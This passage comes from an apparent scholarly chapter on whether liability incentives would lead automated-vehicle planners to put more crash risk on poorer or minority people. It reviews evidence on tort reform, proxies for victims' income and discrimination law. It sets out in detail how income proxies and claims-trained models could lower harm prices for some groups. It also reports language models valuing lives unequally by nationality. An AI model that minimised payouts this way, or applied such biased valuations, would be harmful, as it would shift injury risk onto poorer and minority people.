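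In the main estimates, the reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths, the opposite of what simple deterrence predicts. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that this is because many defendants, such as doctors and drug makers, sell products and services that prevent deaths, which lower liability may make cheaper and easier to get. Victims may also take more care when they expect less compensation. The study cannot separate these explanations.

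The second column, which allows each state its own trend, casts doubt on the total. If accidents were already becoming rarer in a state that passed a reform, the reform could appear to have caused the decline. With separate trends, only two effects remain distinguishable from chance: the increase after deducting insurance payments and, more weakly, the decrease after capping non-economic damages. Another check, meant to account for why states pass reforms, implies that limiting interest cut accidental deaths by 58%, which is hard to believe.

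The increase in deaths after deducting insurance payments fits deterrence best, since this reform can leave an injurer paying nothing. But Rubin and Shepherd (2006) found in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* that the same reform was associated with fewer deaths on the roads. The stronger evidence requirement for punitive damages also reversed direction and was associated with more road deaths. Overall, the reforms were associated with about 7,500 more road deaths. One possible reason for the difference is that a driver sells nothing to the pedestrian he endangers, so lower liability cannot help the pedestrian through cheaper products. It could still help by attracting more emergency doctors to the state.

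Evidence from no-fault insurance, which reduces what careless drivers pay, is also inconclusive. Jotwell describes studies that found a marked increase in road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted such systems, and more sophisticated American studies that found no effect.

The evidence from hospitals supports deterrence somewhat more. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found higher rates of preventable harm in hospitals after states capped non-economic damages. An earlier version, which Jotwell reviewed, compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with twenty-six that did not. Reported avoidable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the states with caps, but deaths did not visibly rise. The increase was gradual, so studies that looked only at the first years after a reform could have missed it. The data came from hospital bills, which leave out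 many injuries, and some other change in health care might explain the result.

Who ends up paying may also matter. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full award from any one of several injurers, even one who was only slightly at fault. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study of American hospital records from 1994 to 2007 in which limiting this rule reduced preventable complications. A doctor who pays only for his own mistakes has more to gain from avoiding them. In the same study, caps on punitive damages increased preventable complications, and caps on non-economic damages had mixed effects.

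Average effects do not show whether injurers take less care of people whose injuries cost less. Rubin and Shepherd (2008) provide more direct evidence in *The Demographics of Tort Reform*, which found that women, children and old people benefited less from malpractice reforms than men and middle-aged people did, and may even have been harmed. The reforms also cut these groups' compensation most, so the pattern fits what unequal deterrence would predict. But these groups use different kinds of medical care from middle-aged men, so a change in which doctors work in a state could affect them differently even if no doctor thought about damages.

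Doctors may respond weakly because they bear so little of the cost. Few negligently injured patients file claims. According to Jotwell, one in six valid claims receives nothing, and doctors' insurance premiums rarely depend on their own records. An operator that insured its own fleet would pay every successful claim itself. Evidence from humans could therefore understate how strongly such an operator would want to reduce payouts, though its vehicles would respond only if their objective included the payouts.

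### Did Chinese drivers respond to the price of a death?

China seems a good place to study whether drivers respond to unequal prices, because killing a pedestrian there could cost much less than disabling one. Journalists have reported that some drivers hit people and then reversed over them to make sure they were dead. Aney and Ho (2018), in *Deadlier Road Accidents?*, cite a magazine report that put typical compensation for a death at $30,000 to $50,000, while lifetime care for a disabled survivor could cost millions. Compulsory insurance paid at most 8,000 yuan towards medical expenses, so a driver at fault could have to pay most of the cost of a severe injury.

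Aney and Ho studied a national road safety law that took effect in May 2004. It made insurance compulsory, introduced penalty points and made drivers liable by default when they hit pedestrians or cyclists. They compared road accidents with fires in each province from 2000 to 2007, assuming the law would affect traffic but not fires. Road accidents and casualties fell, but deaths per accident rose.

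Aney and Ho found no sign that deliberate killing caused this rise. Injuries per accident also rose, though killing injured people would have lowered that number. The rise in deaths per accident was no larger in provinces with expensive health care, where a survivor would cost the driver more. Accidents also did not become deadlier for pedestrians and cyclists. They think it more likely that everyone drove more carefully but safe drivers improved most. Minor accidents would then have fallen faster than serious ones, leaving fewer accidents but a larger share of serious ones.

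The study does not isolate the effect of damages, because the law changed penalties, insurance and liability together, and new national compensation rules took effect in the same month. It also tests for an extreme response, killing someone to save money, and a driver who would never do that might still drive a little faster where an accident would cost less.

China ended the lower compensation rate for rural victims in May 2022, which could provide a cleaner test. Before then, the family of a rural victim in Beijing could claim up to 1.02 million yuan, according to Xinhua's *China to close urban-rural gap in personal injury compensation*. The reform raised the payment for rural victims and left the urban rate unchanged. If drivers respond to the compensation owed for a death, rural residents' deaths should have fallen relative to those of urban residents. But drivers can rarely tell whether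 a pedestrian is registered as rural or urban, so any effect would probably appear as a difference between rural and urban roads, which also differ in policing, traffic and emergency care.

### Avraham's cases

Avraham looks for signs that companies and officials already direct danger towards people whose injuries cost less. The closest example to a written calculation is a Walmart memo leaked in 2005. It proposed adding physical activity to every job, such as having cashiers collect shopping carts, partly to discourage unhealthy people from applying. The memo shows that a large company may put such reasoning in writing, but it concerned employees' health costs, which Walmart paid every year. Avraham found no comparable document about accident victims.

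In health care, Avraham cites a Harvard study of New York hospitals that found more injuries from negligence in hospitals serving many minority patients, although the overall racial differences were not statistically significant. The Institute of Medicine reported in 2002 that racial gaps in care persisted between patients of similar age, income, insurance and severity of illness. Lower expected damages might contribute, but so might prejudice, language barriers or a hospital's lack of money. Another study that Avraham cites suggests that minority patients receive the same standard of care as white patients in the same hospital, and that the differences lie between hospitals. This pattern could arise because owners invest less where expected malpractice damages are lower, or because some owners have less money to invest.

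Polluting plants and waste sites are disproportionately common in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Research that tracked neighbourhoods over time found little evidence that poorer people move near hazardous waste sites for cheap housing or nearby work, so the pattern may come from where companies and officials put these facilities. They could have several motives for choosing such neighbourhoods, including cheap land and weak political opposition. North Carolina, for example, put a toxic waste dump in Warren County, where the ground was unsuitable and most of the residents were poor and Black. Avraham describes the residents as politically powerless, which could explain the choice even if nobody forecast damages.

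In Dickson County, Tennessee, a landfill contaminated the wells of Black and white families. The county commissioners voted unanimously to settle with several white families and ignored a Black family, whose well the state had also left out of a study of the water. Avraham infers that officials worried more about liability to white families. They may have, but discrimination would produce the same result, and nothing in the case shows that lower lost earnings were the reason.

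The incentive is easiest to see with lead paint, which is most common in old, badly maintained housing. Most of the American children it poisons are poor and Black or Latino. Where courts use racial wage tables, a landlord would owe these children less in damages, and so has less reason to remove the paint. But landlords in poor areas also collect lower rents, own older buildings and may have tenants who are less likely to sue. Showing that damages matter would therefore require comparing similar buildings whose owners faced different awards, for instance before and after a state banned racial tables. Avraham cites scholars who explain the incentive but cites no such comparison.

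The last case is a December 1991 memo signed by Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank. It argued that the cost of pollution that damages health depends on the earnings people lose through illness and death, so the pollution should go to "the country with the lowest wages". Lant Pritchett, an economist at the Bank, later said he had drafted the memo and meant it ironically. Avraham treats it as evidence that companies consider liability when choosing where to build, but it concerned the cost to society, not damages a company would pay, and it records no decision to move a plant. It is still the clearest statement of the logic behind earnings-based harm prices, because it reaches its recommendation without mentioning a court.

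Avraham admits that intent is hard to prove without a revealing memo. The decision-makers in all these cases could have had several motives, and only the outcome is visible. A planner's objective, by contrast, is written down, so anyone with access to it can check whether it contains a price for each victim.

### What published planners minimise

Published planners so far provide little support for Casey's prediction that machines would minimise liability. They usually assign weights to collision probability and severity, along with delay, comfort and traffic rules. These weights are not expressed in money, and the planners do not forecast what a court would award.

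A planner published in 2023 brought wide attention to how a vehicle should distribute risk. It minimised risk according to four ethical principles, and its designers argued that this made the distribution fair. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the 2026 study of collective risk, reports the objection that some of these principles can conflict. It adds that the 2023 planner estimated risk only from the vehicle's own point of view. When a car overtakes in another driver's blind spot, for example, it may see the other car clearly while the other driver doesn't know it is there. The two sides can also face very different injuries, as when a car hits a cyclist.

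The 2026 planner defines risk as the expected severity of a collision, so it combines how likely a crash is with how badly it would hurt someone. It calculates this risk separately for each side. In simplified form, the costs are:

cost to self = (w / N) × sum of the vehicle's own risks from N other road users

cost to others = (w / N) × sum of the risks to those N road users

collective cost = (cost to self + cost to others) / 2

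Here w is the weight of risk relative to other aims, such as travel efficiency. The planner adds up the risks over the next few moments, with a discount the designer chooses. An "egoistic" setting uses only the first cost, an "altruistic" setting only the second, and a collective setting the average.

The researchers tested these settings in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a highway. They ran each scenario seven times, varying the setting and how uncertain other road users were about the vehicle's next move. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4–22.3% and raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5–8.7%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk because it put so much risk on the vehicle.

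In one scenario, a vehicle turning left at a junction went before another car arrived in the egoistic setting, but stopped to let that car pass in the collective setting. In a merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a larger one when they could not. These results depend on simulated road users who never reacted to the vehicle, and on levels of uncertainty that the researchers set by hand. They show that changing whose risk counts can move risk from one person to another, but they do not predict how many people a real fleet would injure.

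Severity here means physical harm, so a surgeon and an unemployed person would count equally in the same collision. But the formula divides by N, so the same risk to a cyclist carries five times as much weight when the calculation includes two road users as when it includes ten. If the weight on travel efficiency stays the same, the planner will delay the trip less to protect the cyclist in a crowded scene. Earnings-based prices would need only a small change to the code, multiplying each person's risk by that person's expected damages.

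*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score paths that a planner has already produced. In its example, a car is stuck behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. One score represents a policymaker's concern that the car stay in its lane. Another measures the driver's delay, and a third measures the cyclist's safety and comfort, including the discomfort of having a car close behind. The total also includes a factor that falls as the weights given to the three parties become less equal, and reaches zero if any party's weight is zero.

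That factor would rule out an objective that gave no weight to a person whose death cost the operator nothing. But weighting all three concerns equally did not produce a cautious choice. Overtaking the cyclist with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind scored worst, partly because staying behind scored badly for both the driver and the cyclist. How engineers define each person's interests can matter as much as how they weight them.

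*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models how liability affects a manufacturer's design choices. The manufacturer chooses how much to spend on sensors, human drivers choose how careful to be, and a lawmaker decides how they share the cost of crashes. Each side's share depends on its care compared with the legal standard. If both face the same standard and the automated car takes twice as much care, its maker pays one third of the loss and the human driver pays two thirds. Because the model assumes the same average loss for every type of crash, liability in the model affects how safe the manufacturer makes all its cars but gives it no reason to protect one victim more than another.

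No publicly known patent, research paper or company statement shows a deployed vehicle pricing harm by the victim's income. This is limited reassurance, because companies rarely publish the full objectives of the planners they deploy.

An objective that contains no prices could still expose poorer people to more risk. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that wealthier people will own most automated cars at first, so cars programmed to put their occupants first will shift risk onto people in ordinary cars, who will be poorer on average. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to programme cars this way, because most respondents in a survey of Americans said they would prefer to buy a car that protects its occupants. The egoistic setting in the 2026 simulations, which resembles such a car, left each of the other road users with between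 9% and 29% more risk than the collective setting did.

### Where money enters more directly

Software that plans routes for a fleet often needs to account for money, though a vehicle's steering software may not. Delivery companies already choose routes by comparing drivers' hours, fuel and tolls. They could naturally add the cost of accidents, and the figure could come from an insurer instead of an engineer who had studied damages.

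Some insurers charge by the mile or adjust premiums for speed and hard braking, and many vary their rates by area. Suppose an insurer charged a fleet 12 cents a mile in one neighbourhood and 8 cents in another, based on past claims. The second might have fewer accidents, or it might have twice as many injuries per mile, each costing the insurer a third as much, which would also make its premium two thirds as high. Routing software would save 20 cents on a five-mile trip by using the second neighbourhood, enough to justify a detour of up to 40 seconds if the vehicle's time cost $18 an hour.

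The insurer in this example would base its premiums on what it had paid out in each area, perhaps without considering individual victims. Nobody would have entered a victim's income into the software, and the fleet's engineers might never learn why one area was cheaper. Someone who searched the planner's code for wages or demographic data would find only a list of premiums.

Delivery drones raise the same problem, and their routes are less constrained because they need not follow streets. Drone safety assessments commonly consider how many people live or gather beneath the flight path. A planner that counts those people equally will tend to route drones over empty land. If its operator replaced the count with expected payouts, the planner might route them over a crowded poor district to avoid a thinly populated rich one, and the detour could cost the operator little.

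### Unequal values that nobody specified

Language models provide a different example of unequal valuation. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. They fitted a scale of values to the answers and calculated how many lives in one group the model treated as equal to one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although nobody had given the model these rates.

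The method probably makes such preferences look firmer than they are. The model had to choose between two outcomes and could not rate them equally good. If the fitted value rises only slowly with the number of people saved, even a slight preference for one country turns into a large exchange rate. Questionnaire answers also do not show how the model would behave when controlling something. Still, in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, a language model adjusts the weights a vehicle uses. If a model with unequal preferences did this and could see who was nearby, its preferences might affect the weights even if the engineers had set all harm prices equal.

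## How a planner could infer a victim's likely damages

A planner doesn't know a pedestrian's income, so it cannot directly calculate the damages for injuring that person. But it knows its location and the time, and its cameras record nearby cars and people's apparent ages. Each of these can serve as a proxy, an observable feature that carries information about a hidden one, such as income.

To minimise expected payouts, a planner needs only a proxy that predicts the average payout for people who share the features it can detect. If that average is right, the operator's forecast of its total bill is also right, no matter how many individuals the planner misjudges.

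### Neighbourhood

Location is the easiest proxy to use, because the planner already has a map and census offices publish incomes by area, but it is a weak proxy for an individual's income. *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures* (Moss, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) compared the household incomes of about 3.5 million American adults with the median income of their census tract and found a correlation of only 0.232. About 59% of adults in richer tracts had above-median household incomes, compared with 35% in poorer ones, so using the tract to guess whether someone's household income was above the median would give the wrong answer for 38% of people.

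Income guesses become less accurate as the income brackets get narrower. *On the validity of area-based income measures to proxy household income* found that area-based income figures put at least 85% of households in the wrong tenth of the income distribution, compared with 90% for random guessing.

Smaller areas do not solve the problem. In *Measuring inequities in transportation injuries in a Canadian commuter cohort*, Yeo, Branion-Calles and colleagues (2025) followed about 6.6 million commuters, using neighbourhoods that typically had 400 to 700 residents. A third of low-income commuters lived in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, but an eighth lived in the richest fifth. Even in the poorest fifth, only about 10% of commuters had low incomes.

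These studies use home addresses, but a vehicle encounters people wherever they are walking. Yeo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that traffic injuries often happen close to home, so census figures are probably usable on residential streets, though they would be much less reliable outside a railway station.

### Cars, and people without them

An area's income can be estimated from the cars on its streets. Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, analysed 50 million Street View images from 200 American cities, most of them taken in 2013. Their software found 22 million vehicles and sorted them into 2,657 types by make, model and year. They fitted a simple linear model to census data from 35 of the cities and tested it on the other 165. The correlation between predicted and actual median household income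 was 0.82 across those 165 cities, and 0.87 across zip codes in Tampa. They noted that self-driving cars would gather the same kind of images, and that Tesla's cars were already taking as many every day as the whole study had used.

These correlations describe areas, and a planner can infer much less about a driver from one car. *Applying a Health Equity Lens to Work-Related Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that in 2017 the average vehicle was 12.5 years old in American households earning $15,000 to $24,999, and 8.8 years old in households in the $100,000 range. With averages less than four years apart, many rich households could still have old cars. Looking at many cars reduces this problem. *Socioeconomic Status and Route Characteristics in Relation to Children's Exposure*, a study in Auckland, recorded the ages of 200 cars near each of several schools. The cars were older around schools in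 poorer areas than around the schools they were paired with in richer areas.

Not having a car can also suggest a low income. About 11% of Canadian commuters who walked to work had low incomes, compared with under 4% of those who went by car, truck or van. So a planner could set a lower price on harming a pedestrian than on harming a driver without knowing anything else about them, although it would be wrong to infer that most pedestrians have low incomes.

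### What a camera adds about a person

According to earlier research reviewed in *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can infer socioeconomic status from seemingly innocuous pictures. Their accuracy depends heavily on the trait being inferred and on the pictures.

Age is easier to infer than income. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, gave several models 508 everyday videos by 58 people in China and asked about the person who made each one, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The most accurate model in the main comparison declined to estimate age for about a third of the videos. When it did answer, it chose the correct one of six age bands 73% of the time. Human volunteers were right 56% of the time. A planner would need fewer than six bands, because lost earnings depend mostly on whether someone is a child,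 of working age or retired.

Most of the models chose the correct monthly income band, also from six options, between 10% and 37% of the time. The best model reached 58% but declined to answer for 71% of the videos. Humans scored 23%, and random guessing would score about 17%. The clues to income came mainly from objects in the surroundings, not from the person.

Models seem to do better with more pictures per person. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, asked 251 volunteers for ten photos each that subtly reflected their lives. Single models scored 73 to 79 out of 100 on income level, and systems in which several models questioned one another scored 87 to 94. These scores give credit for near misses, so they are not comparable with the percentages above. The volunteers had also chosen informative photos, and the multi-model systems needed more than three minutes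 per person, while a vehicle approaching a crossing has a few seconds and one view. An operator could still run such an analysis overnight on its stored footage to estimate likely damages by street rather than by person.

Both tests used models that are now well behind the best, so current accuracy may be higher.

Clothing strongly affects what models assume about wealth. For *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 artificial faces and about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time. Six models chose between pairs of words such as "wealthy" and "poor". Clothing style shifted the answers more than any other feature, although the clothing images showed the whole body while the others showed only head and shoulders. Worn or distressed clothes had a larger effect than business dress. Of the 25 word pairs, "wealthy" and "poor" was the second most sensitive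 to appearance, after "stylish" and "unstylish". Because the people are artificial and have no incomes, the study measures the models' assumptions, not their accuracy. But a wrong assumption would be enough to lower a harm price. A planner might then give less room than usual to a well-paid surgeon who is painting a fence in old clothes.

There seem to be no published figures on how well a wheelchair or walking frame predicts damages. Either aid could lower the forecast of lost earnings, since disabled people earn less on average and many people who use walking frames are retired. Moura's *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs* discusses bias in how automated vehicles detect pedestrians. This is a more basic concern, because a harm price cannot protect someone the vehicle has failed to detect.

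Evidence on time of day is just as limited. Yeo and colleagues mention that the hour of a commute might affect injury risk but give no figures. Still, an operator could easily let prices vary by the hour. The people on the pavement outside an office tower may be mostly cleaners at five in the morning and mostly lawyers by nine. The likely victim outside a school at half past eight is a child.

### Cameras against maps

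A map may be more useful than a camera for inferring income. Tan (2026), in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, asked three small vision-language models to score house prices in parts of New York and Chicago on a scale from 0 to 9.9, using ten street photos of each area. The models were off by 2.1 to 3.0 points on average, while the median score of the five nearest areas was off by about 0.2. This gap is exaggerated because the dataset gives every census tract in a zip code the same house price, so a neighbour's score is often exactly right. For population, the neighbours' figures still gave smaller errors than the photos, but by a much narrower margin.

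The house-price and population data come from *CityLens* (2025), a benchmark on which 17 models struggled to predict socioeconomic indicators. An operator that wanted to set harm prices for each street by income would probably start with published statistics and use cameras to update them.

### Two areas, one proxy

Suppose injuring a high earner costs the operator $3 million and injuring a low earner costs $1 million. The planner cannot tell them apart, but it has statistics on two areas. High earners make up 80% of the people in one and 20% in the other. The average prices are:

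0.8 × $3m + 0.2 × $1m = $2.6m

0.2 × $3m + 0.8 × $1m = $1.4m

In the earlier speed model, risk is proportional to D^(−3/4), so the risk in the poorer area is (2.6 / 1.4)^(3/4) = 1.59 times the risk in the richer one. The table uses the same streets and $18 an hour as before.

| Area | Harm price | Speed chosen | Injuries per 10 million trips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% high earners | $2.6m | 20.7 mph | 1.11 |
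| 20% high earners | $1.4m | 24.2 mph | 1.77 |
| Either area at the average price | $2.0m | 22.1 mph | 1.36 |

High earners in the poorer area also receive less care. If the planner could identify them, it would drive at 20 mph near them and injure 1.00 per 10 million trips, but they face the same rate as their neighbours, 1.77. Low earners in the richer area benefit from a price based mostly on their neighbours' higher damages. If the two areas have equal populations and everyone stays in their own area, the average low earner faces 32% more risk than the average high earner. The gap between the areas is 59%, so an audit that compared only areas would overstate the gap between income groups.

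Real areas are usually more mixed than this. With the shares that Moss and colleagues found, 59% and 35%, the prices would be about $2.18 million and $1.69 million. The planner would create 21% more risk in the poorer tracts, but low earners overall would face only about 5% more risk than high earners. Those figures come from dividing the whole country into two halves, and the richest and poorest streets of a single city could differ much more.

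Combining proxies widens the gap again. Suppose low earners are twice as likely as high earners to drive an old car. In the richer area, detecting an old car lowers the odds that the driver is a high earner from 4:1 to 2:1, and the price falls from $2.6 million to $2.33 million. In the poorer area, the same car lowers the price from $1.4 million to $1.22 million. This assumes that area and car age are unrelated among drivers with the same income. If the two clues overlapped, the car's age would change the price less.

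### How a proxy gets into the prices

The most obvious way is for a designer to supply the estimates directly, for instance by entering a harm price for each census tract. Anyone who reads the code can find such a table, and the designer has to decide to create it, so somebody has at least looked at the numbers.

An operator could instead train a model on past claims. Each row of data would list an injury's place and hour, the kind of road user and the amount paid, and training would bring the model's predictions as close as possible to those amounts. Given only the area, the model in this example would predict $2.6 million and $1.4 million without any data on income. Its predictions would also reflect everything else that lowers payments in an area, such as families who never claim or lawyers who turn down small cases. They would reflect who gets hit there, not just who lives there. Yeo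 and colleagues found that people with low incomes were 1.93 times as likely as others to go to hospital with pedestrian injuries, after allowing for differences such as age and how they travelled to work.

Serious injuries are rare, so a price based on one area's claims is unreliable. In the richer area, the average payout would have a standard error of $200,000 even with sixteen claims, and real payouts vary far more than the two amounts in the example. An analyst would therefore have reason to pool claims from similar areas. The analyst would probably judge similarity by income, housing and density, so this standard statistical practice could bring demographic data back into the prices.

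A planner can also absorb these differences with no variable for people at all. Suppose engineers try two speed settings in each area and keep the one with the lower total cost per mile:

| Setting | Cost per mile, richer area | Cost per mile, poorer area |
|---|---:|---:|
| 21 mph | $1.158 | $1.019 |
| 24 mph | $1.199 | $0.992 |

The engineers would keep 21 mph in the richer area and 24 mph in the poorer one. The resulting file would contain only the two speeds, without any prices, and the engineers could truthfully say that they had never considered who lived where.

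Learning this from actual injuries would take far too long. The two speed settings differ in cost by less than three cents a mile in the poorer area, while a single injury costs at least $1 million, so the engineers would need roughly four billion trips at each setting to distinguish the difference from chance. They could get an answer much sooner by counting near misses and multiplying them by the average past payout in each area, which would bring victims' incomes into the estimate.

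### Why deleting income or postcode is not enough

An operator that learned its model priced people by income might delete the columns for income, race and postcode and retrain it. The new model would still be trained to predict payouts, and the remaining columns would still carry much of the same information, a problem computer scientists call redundant encoding. The model can use coordinates in place of a postcode, and if those are removed too, it can use the width of the street or the age of the parked cars.

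The Street View study allows a rough estimate of how much of the price difference would remain if the most sensitive columns were deleted. If cars predicted average payouts as well as they predicted the median incomes of cities, with a correlation of 0.82, a linear model would on average keep 0.82², or about two thirds, of the difference between areas. The two prices would move from $2.6 million and $1.4 million to about $2.4 million and $1.6 million, and the risk ratio would fall from 1.59 to 1.36. More than half of the extra risk would therefore remain, and its cause would be harder to find.

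Deleting every proxy isn't practical, because many have safety uses. A vehicle needs its location to know the speed limit, and it should recognise a child, who may run into the road, or someone with a walking frame, who needs longer to cross. Vehicle age is also relevant to safety. *Do older vehicles affect occupants of all ages equally?* found that the odds of a fatal or suspected serious injury in American crashes rose with vehicle age.

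Vehicle age can lead a planner to give an old car more room or less, depending on the planner's objective. Suppose a collision is 20% more likely to seriously injure the driver of an old car than the driver of a newer one, but the old car's driver has expected damages that are 40% lower. A planner that used the same harm price for everyone would leave the old car more room. A planner minimising payouts would count the risk to its driver as 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 times the risk to the driver of the newer car, and would leave the old car less room. If separate parts of the software predict injuries and set prices, engineers can give vehicle age only to the first. They cannot do this with a single model that predicts payouts directly from the scene, because it learns both effects together.

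The law may treat a proxy differently from the characteristic it stands for. Testing the planner by swapping one person for another can reveal a proxy that nobody intended to use.

### Errors and feedback

Errors in estimating individuals' damages can increase total injuries even when they cancel out in the accounts. Underpricing adds more risk than equal overpricing removes, so the two areas in the example together have about 6% more injuries than they would at a single price of $2 million.

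Other mistakes affect a whole group in the same direction. Liu, Zhang and their colleagues found that two of their models too often placed people in higher socioeconomic categories. A model that did this equally for everyone would make the planner more cautious everywhere, but one that did it only for people in smart clothes would widen the gap. Written records can also override what a camera shows. When Tan gave the models a record that contradicted the correct answer, their answers usually moved towards the record. An outdated neighbourhood label could therefore keep affecting estimates after the neighbourhood had changed.

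Past payments also reflect laws that have since changed. A model trained mainly on Chinese claims from before the 2022 reform would keep estimating rural victims' damages at the old, lower rate. In California, a model could learn to estimate lower damages for women from settlements that predate the 2019 ban on reducing lost-earnings damages because of sex.

What the operator measures determines whether the planner's own driving widens the price gap. If vehicles drive faster in a poorer area, they injure more people, total payouts there rise, and a planner that tracks payouts per mile has some reason to slow down. That correction stops at the speeds in the table above, where the time lost by slowing further would be worth more than the payouts avoided.

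If an operator re-estimated the payout per injury, prices could fall further, because faster driving turns some disabling injuries into deaths, which lead to lower payouts. With the earlier figures for a low-wage worker hit at two different speeds, a planner using a model trained on the new claims would increase its speed by about a further 9%, causing still more deaths. This could continue until a speed limit or some other cost stopped it.

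### One rule in every vehicle

Human drivers also misjudge people, but different drivers misjudge different people. One is impatient with cyclists, another is nervous near schools, and someone who crosses a road every day meets a mixture of them. In *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu (2018) argues that automated vehicles would remove this variety because a manufacturer writes a preference once and copies it into every vehicle. The same kinds of people would then bear the extra risk every time.

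Each choice may look defensible on its own. Liu takes an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises harm hits the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This is at least arguable as a single decision, but as a rule for a whole fleet it puts the extra danger on everyone who took the trouble to protect themselves.

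Liu also imagines an "immunity device", a transmitter that signals automated vehicles to avoid its owner. Giving one to a few people whom society especially wants to protect might seem reasonable, but if many people had one, the devices would have to rank their owners. Liu expects that commercial firms would sell the higher ranks, perhaps through loyalty schemes or insurance. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows how an operator could replace uncertain proxies with an exact signal if pedestrians had a reason to send one.

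This pattern could emerge across companies without any agreement between them, because learning systems with similar goals and constraints can arrive at the same behaviour separately. Two operators that trained planners on claims from the same city would probably both learn that accidents in the same districts led to lower damages, so residents of those districts would be no safer around one fleet than the other. Liu suggests that a hand-written bias may be easier to correct. For example, an engineer can delete a table of prices by census tract, and the next update removes it from every vehicle. Engineers can't make the same fix when each operator's model has learned the prices from its own claims, because there is no table to delete.

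## What anti-discrimination law and vehicle rules forbid

An automated planner might drive faster where the likely victims are poor, or where most residents are Black. Whether this is illegal depends on who acts (a government or a private company), which characteristics the rule protects, which settings it covers, and whether the victim has to prove intent. American civil-rights statutes mostly protect people seeking something from others, such as a job, a home or service in a restaurant. Few of them cover a pedestrian's risk of being hit. Germany, the EU and the United Kingdom have rules, or draft rules, specifically for automated vehicles.

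### Whether American courts may use race-based tables

The U.S. Constitution's Equal Protection Clause forbids states from discriminating by race, and a similar rule binds the federal government. Neither binds private companies, so a constitutional challenge to unequal damages has to start with the court that awards them.

Yuracko and Avraham (2018), in *Valuing Black Lives*, argue that courts violate the Equal Protection Clause when they calculate damages from race-based tables. They reason that the tables classify people by race, and that a court's use of them is state action, which makes the government itself responsible for the discrimination. They also argue that the practice fails strict scrutiny, which allows a racial classification only if it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest.

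The first step holds even though white plaintiffs' damages also depend on their race. That fact might suggest the method treats everyone alike, but the Supreme Court rejected this kind of reasoning when it struck down school segregation and bans on interracial marriage. The step also holds when race is one of several inputs, because race has determined part of the award if changing only the plaintiff's race would change it.

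The second step is harder, because a private party hires the expert who chooses the tables. Yuracko and Avraham rely on *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce private agreements that kept Black buyers out of a neighbourhood. Most courts have since been reluctant to extend that ruling to other private contracts. Yuracko and Avraham argue that it should still cover damages because the awards affect important economic interests and encourage injurers to put risk on minority communities, and because past discrimination by governments helped to cause the gaps in the tables.

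Starr (2023) argues in *Statistical Discrimination* that the award is an act of the state because a judge or jury sets it, and both act for the state. The expert's report is only an argument, like testimony urging a legislature to pass a discriminatory law, which would still be the state's act. Starr adds that if a jury doesn't know the figures depend on race, either the plaintiff's lawyer failed to object or the judge withheld the information, in which case the judge would be discriminating too.

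This argument is convincing for verdicts, but most claims settle. Starr accepts that the clause probably does not apply to a settlement with an individual plaintiff. A ruling against the tables would still improve settlements, because a victim could refuse a low offer and ask a court to calculate damages without using race.

On the third step, defenders say the tables make awards more accurate. Starr answers that race is a weak predictor of how long one person will live, because the gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans was about six years, while individual lifespans have a standard deviation of about fifteen. This does not fully answer the defenders, since a six-year difference could still improve the average forecast over thousands of cases. Starr's stronger replies are that forecasts for children rely on the careers of their grandparents' generation, and that accident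 law often sacrifices accuracy to other aims. For example, most winning plaintiffs cannot recover their lawyers' fees, which leaves them worse off than before the accident.

Briggs (2026), in *Race-Conscious Damages Calculations After SFFA*, argues that the tables were made indefensible by the 2023 Supreme Court decision that ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The universities and the dissenting judges had argued that race still shapes people's lives, that it was one factor among many, that race-conscious programmes had a long history, and that their purpose was benign. These arguments failed, and defenders of race-based damages rely on the same four. The practice dates back to at least 1905, when a federal court in New York reduced a father's award for his drowned son from $3,500 to $2,000 because the son was Black.

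A defender could reply that the tables contain statistics, whereas the universities relied on assumptions about how students of a given race think. Briggs and Starr both answer by citing *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a death-penalty case in which the defence's own expert had testified that being Black made the defendant statistically more likely to be dangerous. The Supreme Court held that his lawyer made a serious error by introducing this evidence, and considered it more harmful because it was statistical.

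The case against racial tables therefore looks strong, but courts have rarely had to decide it. Starr found no appeals court that had reversed a decision to admit figures specific to race or sex. The main rulings against racial tables are still Judge Weinstein's, including *Kimpson*. White notes in *Making Black Lives Matter* that plaintiffs rarely challenge the practice, even when they sue officials for violating constitutional rights. Colorado law still requires courts to accept race-based mortality tables as evidence. Yuracko and Avraham suggest that their argument also counts against tables split by sex, although courts apply a somewhat weaker test to those.

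Like the state reforms described earlier, a complete victory in court would leave most of the differences in harm prices in place. Briggs accepts that a jury could still predict lower earnings for a child because the neighbourhood's schools were poor, even if racial injustice had made them poor. The ruling would also bind only courts, so a private operator could leave the old prices in its planner.

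### What binds an operator towards a stranger

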